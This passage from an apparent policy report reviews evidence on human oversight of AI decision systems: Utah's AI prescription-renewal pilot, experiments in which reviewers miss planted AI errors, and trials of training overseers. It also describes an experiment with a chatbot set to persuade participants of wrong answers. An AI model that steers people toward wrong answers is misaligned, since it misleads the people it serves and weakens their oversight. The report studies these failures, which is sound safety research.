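An earlier pilot in the state uses software from another company, Doctronic, to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians check the first 250 patients before the renewal goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Before the launch, the company said that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care test cases, according to *Prescription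 Refills by AI?*. In the first five months of real renewals, physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. Urgent care and renewals are different tasks, so the drop does not necessarily mean the software got worse, but it is a reason to distrust a score from one task as evidence about another.

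In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that the company rated each disputed case by medical risk and put none above "minor-to-moderate". The office had received no report of a serious safety incident and thought it too early for firm conclusions about performance. Rating disagreements by risk is useful because a disagreement over a 30-day or a 90-day supply matters less than one over a dangerous drug, but the ratings would be more credible if someone other than the company assigned them.

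In the published outline, Nolla's software moves from one stage to the next based on the number of patients treated. A stricter plan would make each step depend on results. For example, advance approval could end only when the upper limit of the confidence interval for the rate of serious mistakes fell below a preset figure. With a limit of 1%, physicians would have to review at least 300 prescriptions in advance, instead of 100, and find no serious mistakes. A single serious mistake would raise the minimum to about 474.

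## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

Utah's pilot protects patients only if the physicians who review the software's prescriptions notice the bad ones. Researchers can test reviewers directly by showing them outputs known to be wrong and counting how many they correct.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran an early test of this kind with a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored the instruments less well than participants without one. Those with the aid missed events when it gave no warning, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

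In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experimental studies published between 2020 and 2023. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people working with AI did significantly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, although studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect either way. The losses came in tasks that involved deciding something, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination usually beat both people and AI alone when people were the better of the two, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

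This finding makes it harder to combine the two safeguards, because an agency that follows the better-than-human threshold uses only systems that outperform people, and adding a person to those systems tended to lower accuracy. The combination may still do better than people did before the system was introduced, so agencies have reason to measure what reviewers add before deciding whether to remove them.

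### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In the experiment with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, the researchers made up the suggestions and presented them as the output of a new AI product. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they missed more than half of the errors.

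Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing some clinicians images that explained the model's predictions did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model.

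*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, found a similar weakness in clinicians, most of them nurses. They accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the right ones. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, so they had some sense of which ones were bad.

A reviewer may give the same wrong answer as the system without having copied it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians saw an AI's wrong diagnosis in 51 consultations, and their first diagnosis matched it in 29 (57%). In another 47 consultations where the AI's wrong diagnosis was hidden, physicians still made the same mistake in 19 (40%). The difference between the two rates could be due to chance. The comparison suggests that many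 of the 29 matching mistakes probably occurred because the patients were hard to diagnose, rather than because physicians relied too much on the AI.

### A heart-sound system that gets worse

A reviewer may also have to notice when a system she has good reason to trust starts to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that simulated such a failure. The paper describes the 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from a system that was supposedly 96% accurate.

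The advice was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound came from a different recording than the audio, which was another sign of a malfunction.

With this advice, participants judged 81% of the first ten recordings correctly but only 58% of the last ten. Since all the advice was wrong by then, 58% is also their catch rate. This is higher than the radiologists' rates, but there were only two possible answers, so anyone who realised that the system was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite. Few seem to have noticed. When asked afterwards in general terms, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, though 18 did when asked specifically about changes in the system.

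In a form of cognitive forcing, half of the participants judged each recording themselves before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer. Their unaided accuracy did not fall over the 40 recordings, so they could still do the task. But after seeing the advice they changed some right answers to wrong ones, and their final accuracy on the last ten recordings was 52%, compared with 65% for participants who saw the advice first. The experiment does not support the idea that an independent first judgment is enough to protect a reviewer from wrong advice.

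Schlicker and colleagues suggest an explanation. Participants' confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the system. They had read that the system was 96% accurate, so they may have doubted themselves when they disagreed with it. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and a larger trial would have to confirm it.

The participants were also not much help while the system worked well. On the first ten recordings, the system alone was right 90% of the time, against 81% for participants using it. They must have wrongly overridden between about 9% of its correct outputs, if none of them caught its one error, and about 21%, if all of them did.

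A hospital's system would probably deteriorate more slowly or irregularly than the one in the experiment, and its doctors could examine the patient. A slower decline might be harder to notice, because each day would look much like the day before. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better able to detect such failures, since they can track results across many patients.

### Outcomes that contradict the system

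In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors could learn that a system was wrong by watching what happened to their patients. They recruited 223 working doctors online, and each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

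For 105 of the doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of their label. These doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

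The labels looked correct when doctors followed them, because more of the "highly sensitive" patients then got the drug. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, and about 14 of the 30 others would. A doctor would have had to compare treated patients across the two groups to see that the labels were meaningless.

That cannot explain what the other 118 doctors did. Among their patients, the drug had no effect, and on average 70% recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the right answer was 0 for both.

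Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some deference was reasonable. The doctors had no other knowledge of the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Members of the public made the same mistake in an earlier version that did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI, so the doctors may have been swayed more by labels in general than by any special trust in machines. But reviewers in real offices work with labels all day, and they usually get less feedback than these doctors did.

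### Help that hides its own cost

Shi and colleagues compared Sonnet with groups of three people voting on the same questions. They collected 35,613 judgments under three conditions from 416 people recruited online.

In one condition, people had no help. In another, they saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The answers were in random order, and they could not see how confident Sonnet was in each. In the third, Gemini split the question into smaller parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

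Sonnet's suggestions barely changed overall accuracy, but they coincided with a large change in where people were right:

| Questions | No help | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet wrong when answering alone | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Sonnet right when answering alone | about 76% | about 84% |

Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of the questions. A drop of 16.1 percentage points on those questions lowers overall accuracy by about 5.6 points, and a rise of 7.3 points on the rest adds about 4.8, so the two nearly cancel out. An agency that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the help made little difference, and would miss that its reviewers were correcting far fewer of the system's errors.

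The pattern was the same with Gemini's help. People were slightly more accurate overall than without help, at 64.5%, but on the questions Gemini got wrong, their accuracy was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work.

Giving people alternatives did not solve the problem. On questions about deception where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, only 11% of the people who chose from the list picked the right answer, which is worse than picking at random. They could not tell which answer Sonnet preferred, so they were not following its ranking. The wrong answer may have come with a better-sounding rationale, or people may have been prone to the same mistake as the model.

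Some of the lost corrections were important. Without AI help, groups recognised 89.7% of a set of unsafe robot plans. This fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's help, while accuracy on safe plans rose. An office that mainly wants to prevent harm might prefer groups without AI help, even if they raised more false alarms.

The effect also varied greatly by task. Both kinds of help were associated with gains of over 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but Sonnet's suggestions were associated with a 26-point drop on one set of factual questions. People may have received worse advice on those factual questions than Sonnet's measured accuracy implies, because the version that made the suggestions could not search the web, while the version tested for accuracy could.

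Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused the drop in corrections. They ran the three conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026 and have no record of assigning people at random, so more careful people may have ended up in the condition without help. They also had to correct two problems in their data. In one set of questions, they had counted about seven answers per question without help and about three with it, which matters because larger groups vote more accurately. In another set, their software had discarded a quarter of the answers given without help because of their format.

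Even so, the drop was large and occurred with two models and two kinds of help. The randomized experiments with doctors also found that people often abandon good judgments after seeing bad advice. Until someone shows otherwise, it is reasonable to expect the same in an office.

### When reviewers can check the advice

The most encouraging experiment concerns default judgments, in which a court rules for one side because the other did not respond. Research attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each debt case against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford team and its colleagues audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment.

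The team built a tool that checks seven requirements and quotes the passages in the case file that support each recommendation. The team then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them access to the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases. Students with the tool were right on about 94% of the requirements, compared with 88% for those without it. They also took 26% less time.

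Students who used the tool also did slightly better than the tool alone, by one to three percentage points on six of the seven requirements. This is the synergy that Gaube and colleagues describe, although the difference was too small to rule out chance. They corrected most of the tool's mistakes. In a few cases, they accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that students without the tool had judged correctly.

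Most of the overall improvement came from rejecting fewer valid cases, but some came from catching bad ones. Students with the tool noticed that the creditor had asked the court for more than its original complaint allowed in 17 out of 18 reviews, compared with 11 for students without it. They did no better at spotting unproven addresses, catching 12 out of 19, compared with 13 for students without the tool, though all these numbers are small.

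The quotations probably explain much of the difference from the experiment by Shi and colleagues. A student who reads that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 can check the cited page for that date. A short rationale for why an AI system is or isn't lying gives the reviewer much less to check. The court tool was also right about 93% of the time, so students who accepted everything would have beaten the unaided group.

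People may also reject advice too often. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes 1,300 assessments of ear images by professors and residents, who gave a diagnosis before and after seeing an AI's. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. They rejected the AI's diagnosis in 104 cases, but their final answer was right in only 33. Professors rejected the AI's diagnoses more often than residents did.

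Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, report that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's predictions and their own assessments as independent evidence, which makes agreement between the two seem more reassuring than it is. Their performance did improve when they had additional information about the patient that the AI lacked.

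That last result fits a reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues of an earlier experiment in which people and a language model together had outperformed either alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have succeeded simply by answering the questions they knew the answers to and trusting the model on the rest. Reviewers who do this add only what they know and the model doesn't, and that will shrink as models improve.

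Reviewers do not necessarily catch more errors when they do more research. In one of their experiments, Recchia and colleagues let participants check a model's long answers online. Afterwards the participants were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A benefits specialist who can call an applicant's employer is better placed to catch errors, because the employer has information that the software lacks.

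### Noticing an error and changing the result

A reviewer may recognise a mistake and still not correct it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, 26 of which were suitable for the analysis. Each was at least two points from the original. The reviewers knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

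Reviewers objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They noticed 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. But they revised their own scores about as rarely after seeing a planted error (21% of the time) as after seeing a correct score (17%).

This is less alarming than it sounds because the experts had already scored the videos themselves, so the right response to a bad suggestion was often to leave their own score alone. When they did revise a score after seeing a planted error, only 17% of the changes moved towards the error. They would have been more at fault in an office where the system's output stands unless the reviewer replaces it, because an error they objected to but didn't correct would remain.

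The experts also missed an error that the AI noticed. One video about cell division placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, including one who said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A reviewer like this might well override the AI's correct objection.

Reviewers may also respond differently to the same mistake depending on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, because some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. They also showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work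 out the fair mark by counting.

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had proposed it gave final marks that were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 points for teachers who thought an AI had proposed it. After a statistical adjustment, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.3 points, which makes the distance from the fair mark 22% larger under the AI label. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

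The label had a modest effect. More strikingly, teachers in both groups left about half of a three-point error uncorrected, although they had everything they needed to find the right mark. Each graded only one imaginary exercise, in return for a small donation to charity, so some may not have bothered to count.

The direction of the error still matters, because benefits specialists who behaved like these teachers would correct an unfair refusal less fully from software than from a person, but would correct an overpayment equally well from either. Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred most to the AI, and an agency might be inclined to choose such people as reviewers. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's competence. That explanation is somewhat at odds with their finding that teachers, on average, rated the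 AI below a human colleague.

### Discriminatory recommendations

Discrimination is particularly hard for a reviewer to catch because it often becomes visible only when many decisions are compared. A lender may have a plausible reason for refusing each of ten foreign applicants and still treat foreigners worse than citizens with similar finances.

In a European Commission experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated. Both groups followed the advice about 55% of the time. The fair system reduced gender bias in participants' decisions but not nationality bias.

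EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the research, concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and "may even perpetuate it". The professionals rejected plenty of advice, but at equal rates whether or not it was discriminatory, which supports the conclusion that they did not filter out biased advice. In this experiment, changing the system did more against gender bias than having a person review its advice. An employer could also look for bias by comparing outcomes across all its applicants, which no reviewer can do from a single file.

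### How accurate can the system be before review does harm?

Several of these experiments give both a catch rate, *c*, and a wrong-override rate, *w*, or figures close to them. Review makes results more accurate only if the system's own accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *w*):

| Reviewers | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Review helps only if the system's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 49% |
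| Most experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 72% |
| Groups shown Sonnet's suggestions | 21% | 16% | 56% |
| Clinicians, mostly nurses | at most 50% | about 17% | about 75% |
| Teaching experts, if they had acted on every objection | 44% | 10% | 81% |

None of these groups would improve a system that is right 90% of the time unless they became much less likely to override its correct outputs. That might happen with a better system, since people tend to defer more to one that is usually right, but they would probably also catch fewer errors.

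The law students are the exception because they slightly improved on a tool that was already right about 93% of the time. To do that, they must have had a catch rate more than twelve times their wrong-override rate. The best ratio in the table is between four and five. The students had recent training, a checklist of specific requirements and a quotation for each recommendation, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

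### Rare errors and real consequences

In nearly all these experiments, the system was wrong far more often than an agency would tolerate. The radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions among the last 40 mammograms. At an error rate of 1%, each radiologist would have had to read about 1,200 mammograms to see 12 errors. Few researchers can ask that of 27 radiologists, so experiments show little about how well people catch rare mistakes. The research on complacency suggests that people would do worse when mistakes are rare.

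Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. The heart-sound system was wrong about recordings that participants could often judge correctly by themselves. Dong and colleagues kept only the planted errors that an expert could verify from the video. Real systems tend to fail on difficult cases, where people struggle too. For example, the groups without help also struggled with the questions that Sonnet got wrong.

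Unlike most of these participants, skilled reviewers know the work, can often get more information and may have to answer for their mistakes. But experience doesn't always protect them from error. It helped the radiologists, while Schlicker and colleagues found that it made no difference with heart sounds. Even physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course reasoned significantly worse after receiving flawed advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

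Reviewers can miss errors even when their decisions have real consequences. Among 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six that the Los Angeles court should have refused outright, but the court approved them all. Law students working without the tool rejected the seriously defective cases in 8 of 11 reviews. They had less experience than the court's staff and nothing at stake, but they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case.

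## Trials of training for overseers

To judge MiCARA's flags well, a Michigan benefits specialist would need to know how often they are wrong, so she can decide how closely to check them. She would also need to know which files the software tends to misread, perhaps those of people who work irregular shifts, and what information it lacks, such as a letter that arrived after it checked the file. And she would need a way to check a flag without the software, for example by calling the employer.

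A general course in AI literacy explains how AI systems work and why they make mistakes, but it teaches an overseer almost nothing about the error rate and weak spots of the particular system she oversees. Training on that system's failures can teach her both. In practice with feedback, she reviews outputs and then learns which ones were wrong.

Training people on a single system is expensive to prepare because experts usually write the material for one use. MIT News describes an attempt by researchers at MIT and IBM to produce this material automatically. Training is also harder to design when nobody can say for certain which decision was right. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training Towards Critical Use* that most research on such training assumes the correct answers are known, which is seldom the case for social workers and judges. They propose teaching people to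 weigh a prediction against their own knowledge.

### Physicians with a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, NEJM AI) reports a randomised trial of the physicians mentioned earlier, who reasoned worse after flawed advice. All 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

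Physicians offered only accurate advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the damage in the three with bad advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the cases with sound advice, it scored only about 62% on the others. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some may not have seen the errors.

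The trial is good evidence that bad advice still influences people who have had a fair amount of general training. It cannot show how much the training helped, because every participant had received it. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial, lists such training as a condition of entry. If untrained physicians would have scored 85% with accurate advice and 60% with flawed advice, the training prevented more than half of the harm from flawed advice. If they would have scored 85% and 73%, it prevented almost none. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need four groups, trained and untrained, each with accurate or flawed advice. A later trial of reminders, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cannot measure it either, because all 72 physicians enrolled were AI-trained.

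### Warnings and short lessons

Warnings are the simplest form of training. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested them in four small experiments with 131 people in total. Participants classified shapes or distinguished photographs from AI-generated images. The advice they received was right about 90% of the time, except during a period in the middle, when its accuracy fell in steps to 45%. The researchers told all participants that the supposed AI could make errors. They also told half of them to stay cautious and that their own intuition was a useful guide to those errors.

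The extra warning made hardly any difference. Warned participants accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice, and the others accepted 46.0%. The warned group also gained slightly less from correct advice.

A slightly longer lesson did worse in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025). Thirty-six Estonian high-school students received eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong. Half the students, chosen at random, first spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. They accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, against 55.9% for students who had read only a short introduction, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, against 19.1%, a statistically significant difference.

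To catch an error, a student had to reject the wrong answer and then find the right one. Across both groups, students rejected 69 of the 144 wrong answers they saw but solved the puzzle in only 22 of those 69 cases, so their catch rate was about 15% (22 of 144). They had four options left after rejecting an answer, so guessing alone would have solved about 17 of the 69.

Longer lessons with some practice look more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils at a French middle school who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. At the workshop, pupils predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, and revised it if the answer fell short. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems using a chatbot and suggested prompts, some of which were too vague to work. Those who had attended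 the workshop used the vague prompts less often and judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. When they did use a vague prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others.

The table shows how often people in each study rejected wrong items and how often they rejected right ones. For the French pupils, vague prompts count as wrong and well-written prompts as right. The last column subtracts the second rate from the first, so someone who rejected items at random would have a gap of zero.

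| Lesson | Wrong ones rejected, with and without the lesson | Right ones rejected, with and without the lesson | Gap in points, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stay cautious (Peters and Scharlau) | 56% and 54% | 15% and 14% | 41 and 40 |
| Four-minute text (Puppart and Aru) | 51% and 44% | 37% and 19% | 14 and 25 |
| Two-hour workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | 49% and 33% | 26% and 21% | 23 and 12 |

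Only the workshop was associated with a much wider gap. This evidence is limited because the school assigned whole classes by timetable, 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, and the widening was not statistically significant. The pupils' better judgment of the chatbot's answers was statistically significant, and judging answers is closer to an overseer's work.

Some short texts have helped. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which a brief warning that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data made people accept bad advice less often. The warning gave them some idea of when to be suspicious. Puppart and Aru also cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), whose five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. Puppart and Aru's own trial had only 36 students, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

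A warning may also fail because the person already knows about the risk. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports interviews with software engineering students, some of whom knew that AI could give them false information and accepted the risk. Many described deadlines that left them little control over how they worked. Some with looser deadlines said they used the time to do their own research. A training course is unlikely to make up for the lack of time in a benefits office that gives its specialists four minutes per file.

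### Practising with failures

The best evidence for training comes from the Berlin Institute of Technology, where engineering students looked after a spacecraft's simulated air supply. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid at any time by calling up readings from tanks, valves and sensors, but they also had other tasks.

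In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey told all 24 students that the aid might fail and that they should check it. Half then practised with an aid that worked perfectly. For the other half, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them after each round how well they had detected faults.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 20% caught the missed fault, compared with 82% of those who had practised with failures. Each group had about ten people, so the true effect of practice could be a good deal smaller.

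The warned students soon caught up with the practised ones. When the aid missed another fault, 22% of the warned group overlooked it, against 18% of the practised group. The warned group had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the practice session. There is still a strong argument for holding the session, because outside a simulator the first failure may kill somebody.

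The students did not apply the lesson to other kinds of error. On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had made them look at the instruments more often when there was no alarm, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than before. In an earlier Berlin experiment, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the instruments more closely when there was no alarm.

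If benefits specialists behave the same way, practising on MiCARA's false flags will not help them find the errors it fails to flag, so they would need practice on both.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger version with 88 students to test how long the effect of a failure lasts. They warned all the students that the aid was imperfect. For half of them, its first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row before a final wrong one. Of the 44 students who had seen the early failure, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.4%).

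The extra caution lasted for the whole session, which took about two hours for the students who saw twenty correct diagnoses. Students who had an early failure looked up 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for those who did not. The early-failure group's trust in the aid recovered slowly but never reached the other group's level.

Even the 2010 students who had seen no failure did much better than the students in the 2008 experiment, only about a quarter of whom rejected the wrong diagnosis. The 2010 students had to pass a 45-minute test of finding and managing faults without the aid before they could take part. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but it is plausible that people check a machine better when they can do the task themselves.

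Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had called up every reading that contradicted it, but four of those five seemed to have taken in little of what they saw. Bainbridge similarly worried that operators who write down numbers in a log might not take them in.

Neither experiment measured how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so the training's effect on the wrong-override rate is unknown. A student who had become suspicious of every diagnosis would have counted as a success. The experiments also didn't retest the students days or months later.

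### What feedback teaches

The Berlin students had to discover the aid's failure before they could learn from it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

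When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the reliable chatbot was no more persuasive than the unreliable one. Four corrections were enough to change how much people trusted a chatbot.

But feedback mainly taught participants how far to trust the chatbot as a whole. They were generally no harder to persuade of a false answer than of a true one, unless they had been very confident to begin with. An overseer needs the more difficult skill of recognising the occasional bad output from a system that is usually right.

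Most offices also provide little feedback. A specialist who approves a wrong refusal may never hear of it. In the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, even doctors who saw every patient's outcome failed to notice that the AI's labels were meaningless, because outcomes are much harder to interpret than being told directly that the output was wrong. A trainer has to tell specialists when an output is wrong, which requires a stock of old cases with carefully checked answers.

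### Does the problem resist training?

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who proposed the better-than-human threshold, argue that training mostly fails to reduce complacency. The trials of warnings and short texts mostly support this view. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also supports it, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

The 2010 review's conclusion that training cannot prevent the bias does not fit the Berlin results if "prevent" means "reduce". In one experiment, practice with failures cut missed faults from 80% to 18%. In another, a single early failure cut the number of people following a wrong diagnosis by more than three-quarters. Manzey co-wrote the review and the papers on both experiments, so "prevent" probably means "eliminate" in the review. In that sense the conclusion is true, since two of the 44 students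 who saw an early failure still followed the wrong diagnosis.

The argument for the threshold still holds if the training an agency can realistically provide leaves too many errors, and there is little evidence either way on whether it does. The strongest results come from students in a simulator, who were tested on failures much like the ones they had practised on. No trial described here followed people for longer than two days. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a paper on how people learn from checking AI answers, reviews older research showing that performance during practice poorly predicts what people remember later. People also seldom notice without prompting that a rule they have learned applies to a new case.

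An agency could reasonably try having overseers practice with its own system's failures every few months. It would have much less reason to rely on a general course or a warning, even though either might satisfy the legal duties to train staff.

### Choosing people instead of training them

Some people are much better than others at spotting certain errors, even before training. In one test of matching unfamiliar faces, individual passport officers scored from 57% to 95%, but as a group they did no better than untrained members of the public. An agency that picked its reviewers from the top of that range would improve its accuracy more than training did in most trials.

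*The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgments of how alike two faces look with those of six face-recognition systems. Nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of face recognition, and their ability varied widely. Dobolyi told CU Boulder Today (*Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?*, 2026) that an average person may be no better than a given system, and that organisations should measure how good their reviewers are, as they would with a model.

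The study tested how people judge similarity, not whether they can catch a system's errors. The people with the best scores agreed most with the algorithms. Much of that agreement must come from both being right. But if strong recognisers and the algorithms also confuse the same pairs of strangers, an agency that selects such people will get accurate reviewers who share some of the system's mistakes. The agency would do better to test candidates on false matches from its own system.

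Professional experience is a weaker guide to how well someone will oversee an AI than an agency might hope. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on tutoring decisions. When shown only the AI's label, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions that the AI got wrong, and the public on 76%. But tutors also rejected more of its right advice, 21% against 13%. Tutors therefore rejected wrong advice more often than right advice by about 13 points, and the public by about 12, so the tutors were more sceptical but hardly any better at telling good advice from bad. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the radiologists who read mammograms with made-up suggestions, those with moderate experience rated only 24.8% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, close to the 20% of the least experienced and far below the 46% of the most experienced.

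Asking people how well they perform will not work either. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), participants working with a highly accurate system had only weak insight into their own performance. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their results with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

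Selection and training can also complement each other. AI-generated faces now fool even "super-recognisers", people with exceptional ability to recognise real faces. *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (PetaPixel, 2025) describes a study of 664 people in which five minutes of training improved detection. Reviewers selected for their skill at one task may be of little use against a new kind of error until someone shows them what to look for.

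### What a competence test would measure

A training certificate shows that someone attended a course, and their opinion of the course adds little evidence of competence. The Estonian students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines competence more strictly, as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

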